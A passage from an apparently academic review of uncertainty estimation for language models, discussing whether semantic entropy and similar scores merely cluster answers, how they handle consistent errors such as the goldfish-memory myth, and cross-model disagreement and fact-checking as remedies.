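A model that gives a wrong answer may still contain the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, decoded the middle layers of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity. In a substantial fraction of failures, the first token of the correct answer scored higher than the first tokens of rival answers to similar questions, but the final layer favoured another token. They call this decodability, not knowledge. Their test can't be used as it stands to detect wrong answers, because it requires the correct answer in advance.

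### Whether the scores only cluster answers

Chen and colleagues take consistent errors as a sign that the whole approach is mistaken. They argue that the leading uncertainty scores are forms of clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly, and the eigenvalue score does so through their similarities. Clustering can find points that lie close together but can't establish that the group corresponds to anything real, so these scores can detect that answers agree but not whether they are correct.

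Their case for including P(True) is weaker. They plot the internal states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and show that answers with high and low P(True) lie in different regions. A perfect truth detector based on those states would also separate answers this way, so the plot does not show that P(True) merely clusters beliefs.

As further evidence, they report that methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. The top 10% of questions for semantic entropy and for P(True) overlapped by 8%, as mentioned earlier. The overlap was 13% between semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score, and 22% between the eigenvalue score and P(True). Independent random choices would overlap by about 5%.

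The 13% overlap is surprisingly low, since semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score both measure agreement among sampled answers. Ties may partly explain it. With few samples, many questions have the same entropy, so which of them fall in the top 10% is arbitrary. The overlaps also come from a single model and dataset. They are a good reason to distrust any one score's list of uncertain questions, but they do not show that all the methods are clustering.

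Agreement alone cannot show whether a repeated answer is true or false. This is the sound part of the argument, and it does not depend on the comparison with clustering.

#### Two replies

Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy only for arbitrary errors, which is a fair defence of the method. But its usefulness then depends on what share of errors are arbitrary, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this share falls as models grow.

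The other reply is that a measure of a model's uncertainty should be low when the model is sure. Chen and colleagues argue that a score must catch confident mistakes to be useful for safety. They also point out that researchers who evaluate scores against correct answers already expect them to track truth. Both points concern what users need, so they don't show that the score measures the model's belief wrongly.

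Whether the second reply works depends on what epistemic uncertainty means and where the error came from. This table shows how high epistemic uncertainty should be for three kinds of consistent error:

| Meaning of epistemic uncertainty | Misconception common in training texts | Accident of one model's training | Error that a better prompt would fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of confidence in any answer | Low | Low | Low under the bad prompt |
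| Disagreement among plausible models | Low | High | High if the prompt misleads only some of them |
| Distance from the true answer | High | High | High |
| Distance from the best-prompted model | Low | Low | High |

The reply holds throughout the first row if samples show what the model believes. It fails throughout the third row, where a score of zero for the goldfish answer is wrong. The last row is the version that Bakman and colleagues use. It covers the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, but not a misconception that persists under every prompt.

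Chen and colleagues also propose two tests that focus on dangerous errors. One computes AUROC only among the answers with the lowest uncertainty, which would be useful because confident mistakes are found there. The other counts how many errors a score flags while flagging fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This second test would not serve their purpose, because the limit is so strict that a score can flag only the answers with the highest uncertainty, and it could do well while missing every confident mistake.

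### Evidence from outside the model

One model may consistently make a mistake that another does not. Tan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently got wrong. The overlap might be larger between models of similar size, since the bigger model could probably answer many of the questions correctly. Still, the small overlap suggests that many consistent errors result from the way one model was trained, and that disagreement among models would help reveal them.

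Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score on this idea. Let $S_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity among one model's answers and $S_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. Their total uncertainty is

$$U = \underbrace{(1-S_{\text{self}})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{self}}-S_{\text{cross}})}_{\text{epistemic}} = 1-S_{\text{cross}}.$$

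Suppose the model always says that a goldfish remembers for three seconds. Of four other models, three always say months and one always says three seconds. If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, $S_{\text{self}}$ is 1 and $S_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.25. The model's own answers suggest no uncertainty, but the total uncertainty is 0.75. If all four other models shared the misconception, the total would be zero.

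In tests on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers replaced ten samples from one model with two from each of the five. The average AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA and by 0.14 on CoQA. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers that a model gave most consistently, the epistemic part of the uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it detects some confident mistakes.

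The gain was small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, but shared misconceptions would also make the gain small. Their derivation assumes that the average of the models' answer distributions matches the true distribution, and this assumption fails when most of the models have learned the same falsehood. They acknowledge that the score can be too low when the models were trained on similar data.

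Even where the score works, it measures how far other models' answers differ from a given model's, not that model's own knowledge. The model's agreement with itself cancels out of the total. With two models, both get the same total, even if only one answers correctly. With more, a model that is alone in answering correctly gets a high uncertainty score. The score is a useful additional check, but the gain in AUROC may come from the other models' knowledge or from how hard the question is for all of them.

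Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, then combined a probe trained on the second model's internal states with one trained on the first model's. On consistent errors, this raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered and a 72-billion-parameter one read, the best combination on SciQ used only the larger model's probe. As in Xiao and colleagues' tests, the larger model was probably just checking the answer, which is no evidence about whether the smaller model was unsure.

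Chen and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single claims and comparing each with search results or a knowledge base. This could catch the goldfish error even if every model shared it, as long as the checker found a reliable page and not one that repeats the myth. But the verdict depends only on the claim, so it would be the same for a lucky guess as for a fact the model had learned. Evaluating such a checker with labels from the same search process would also be circular, because a mistaken source could produce the same error in both the verdict and the label, and the verdict would then be counted as correct.
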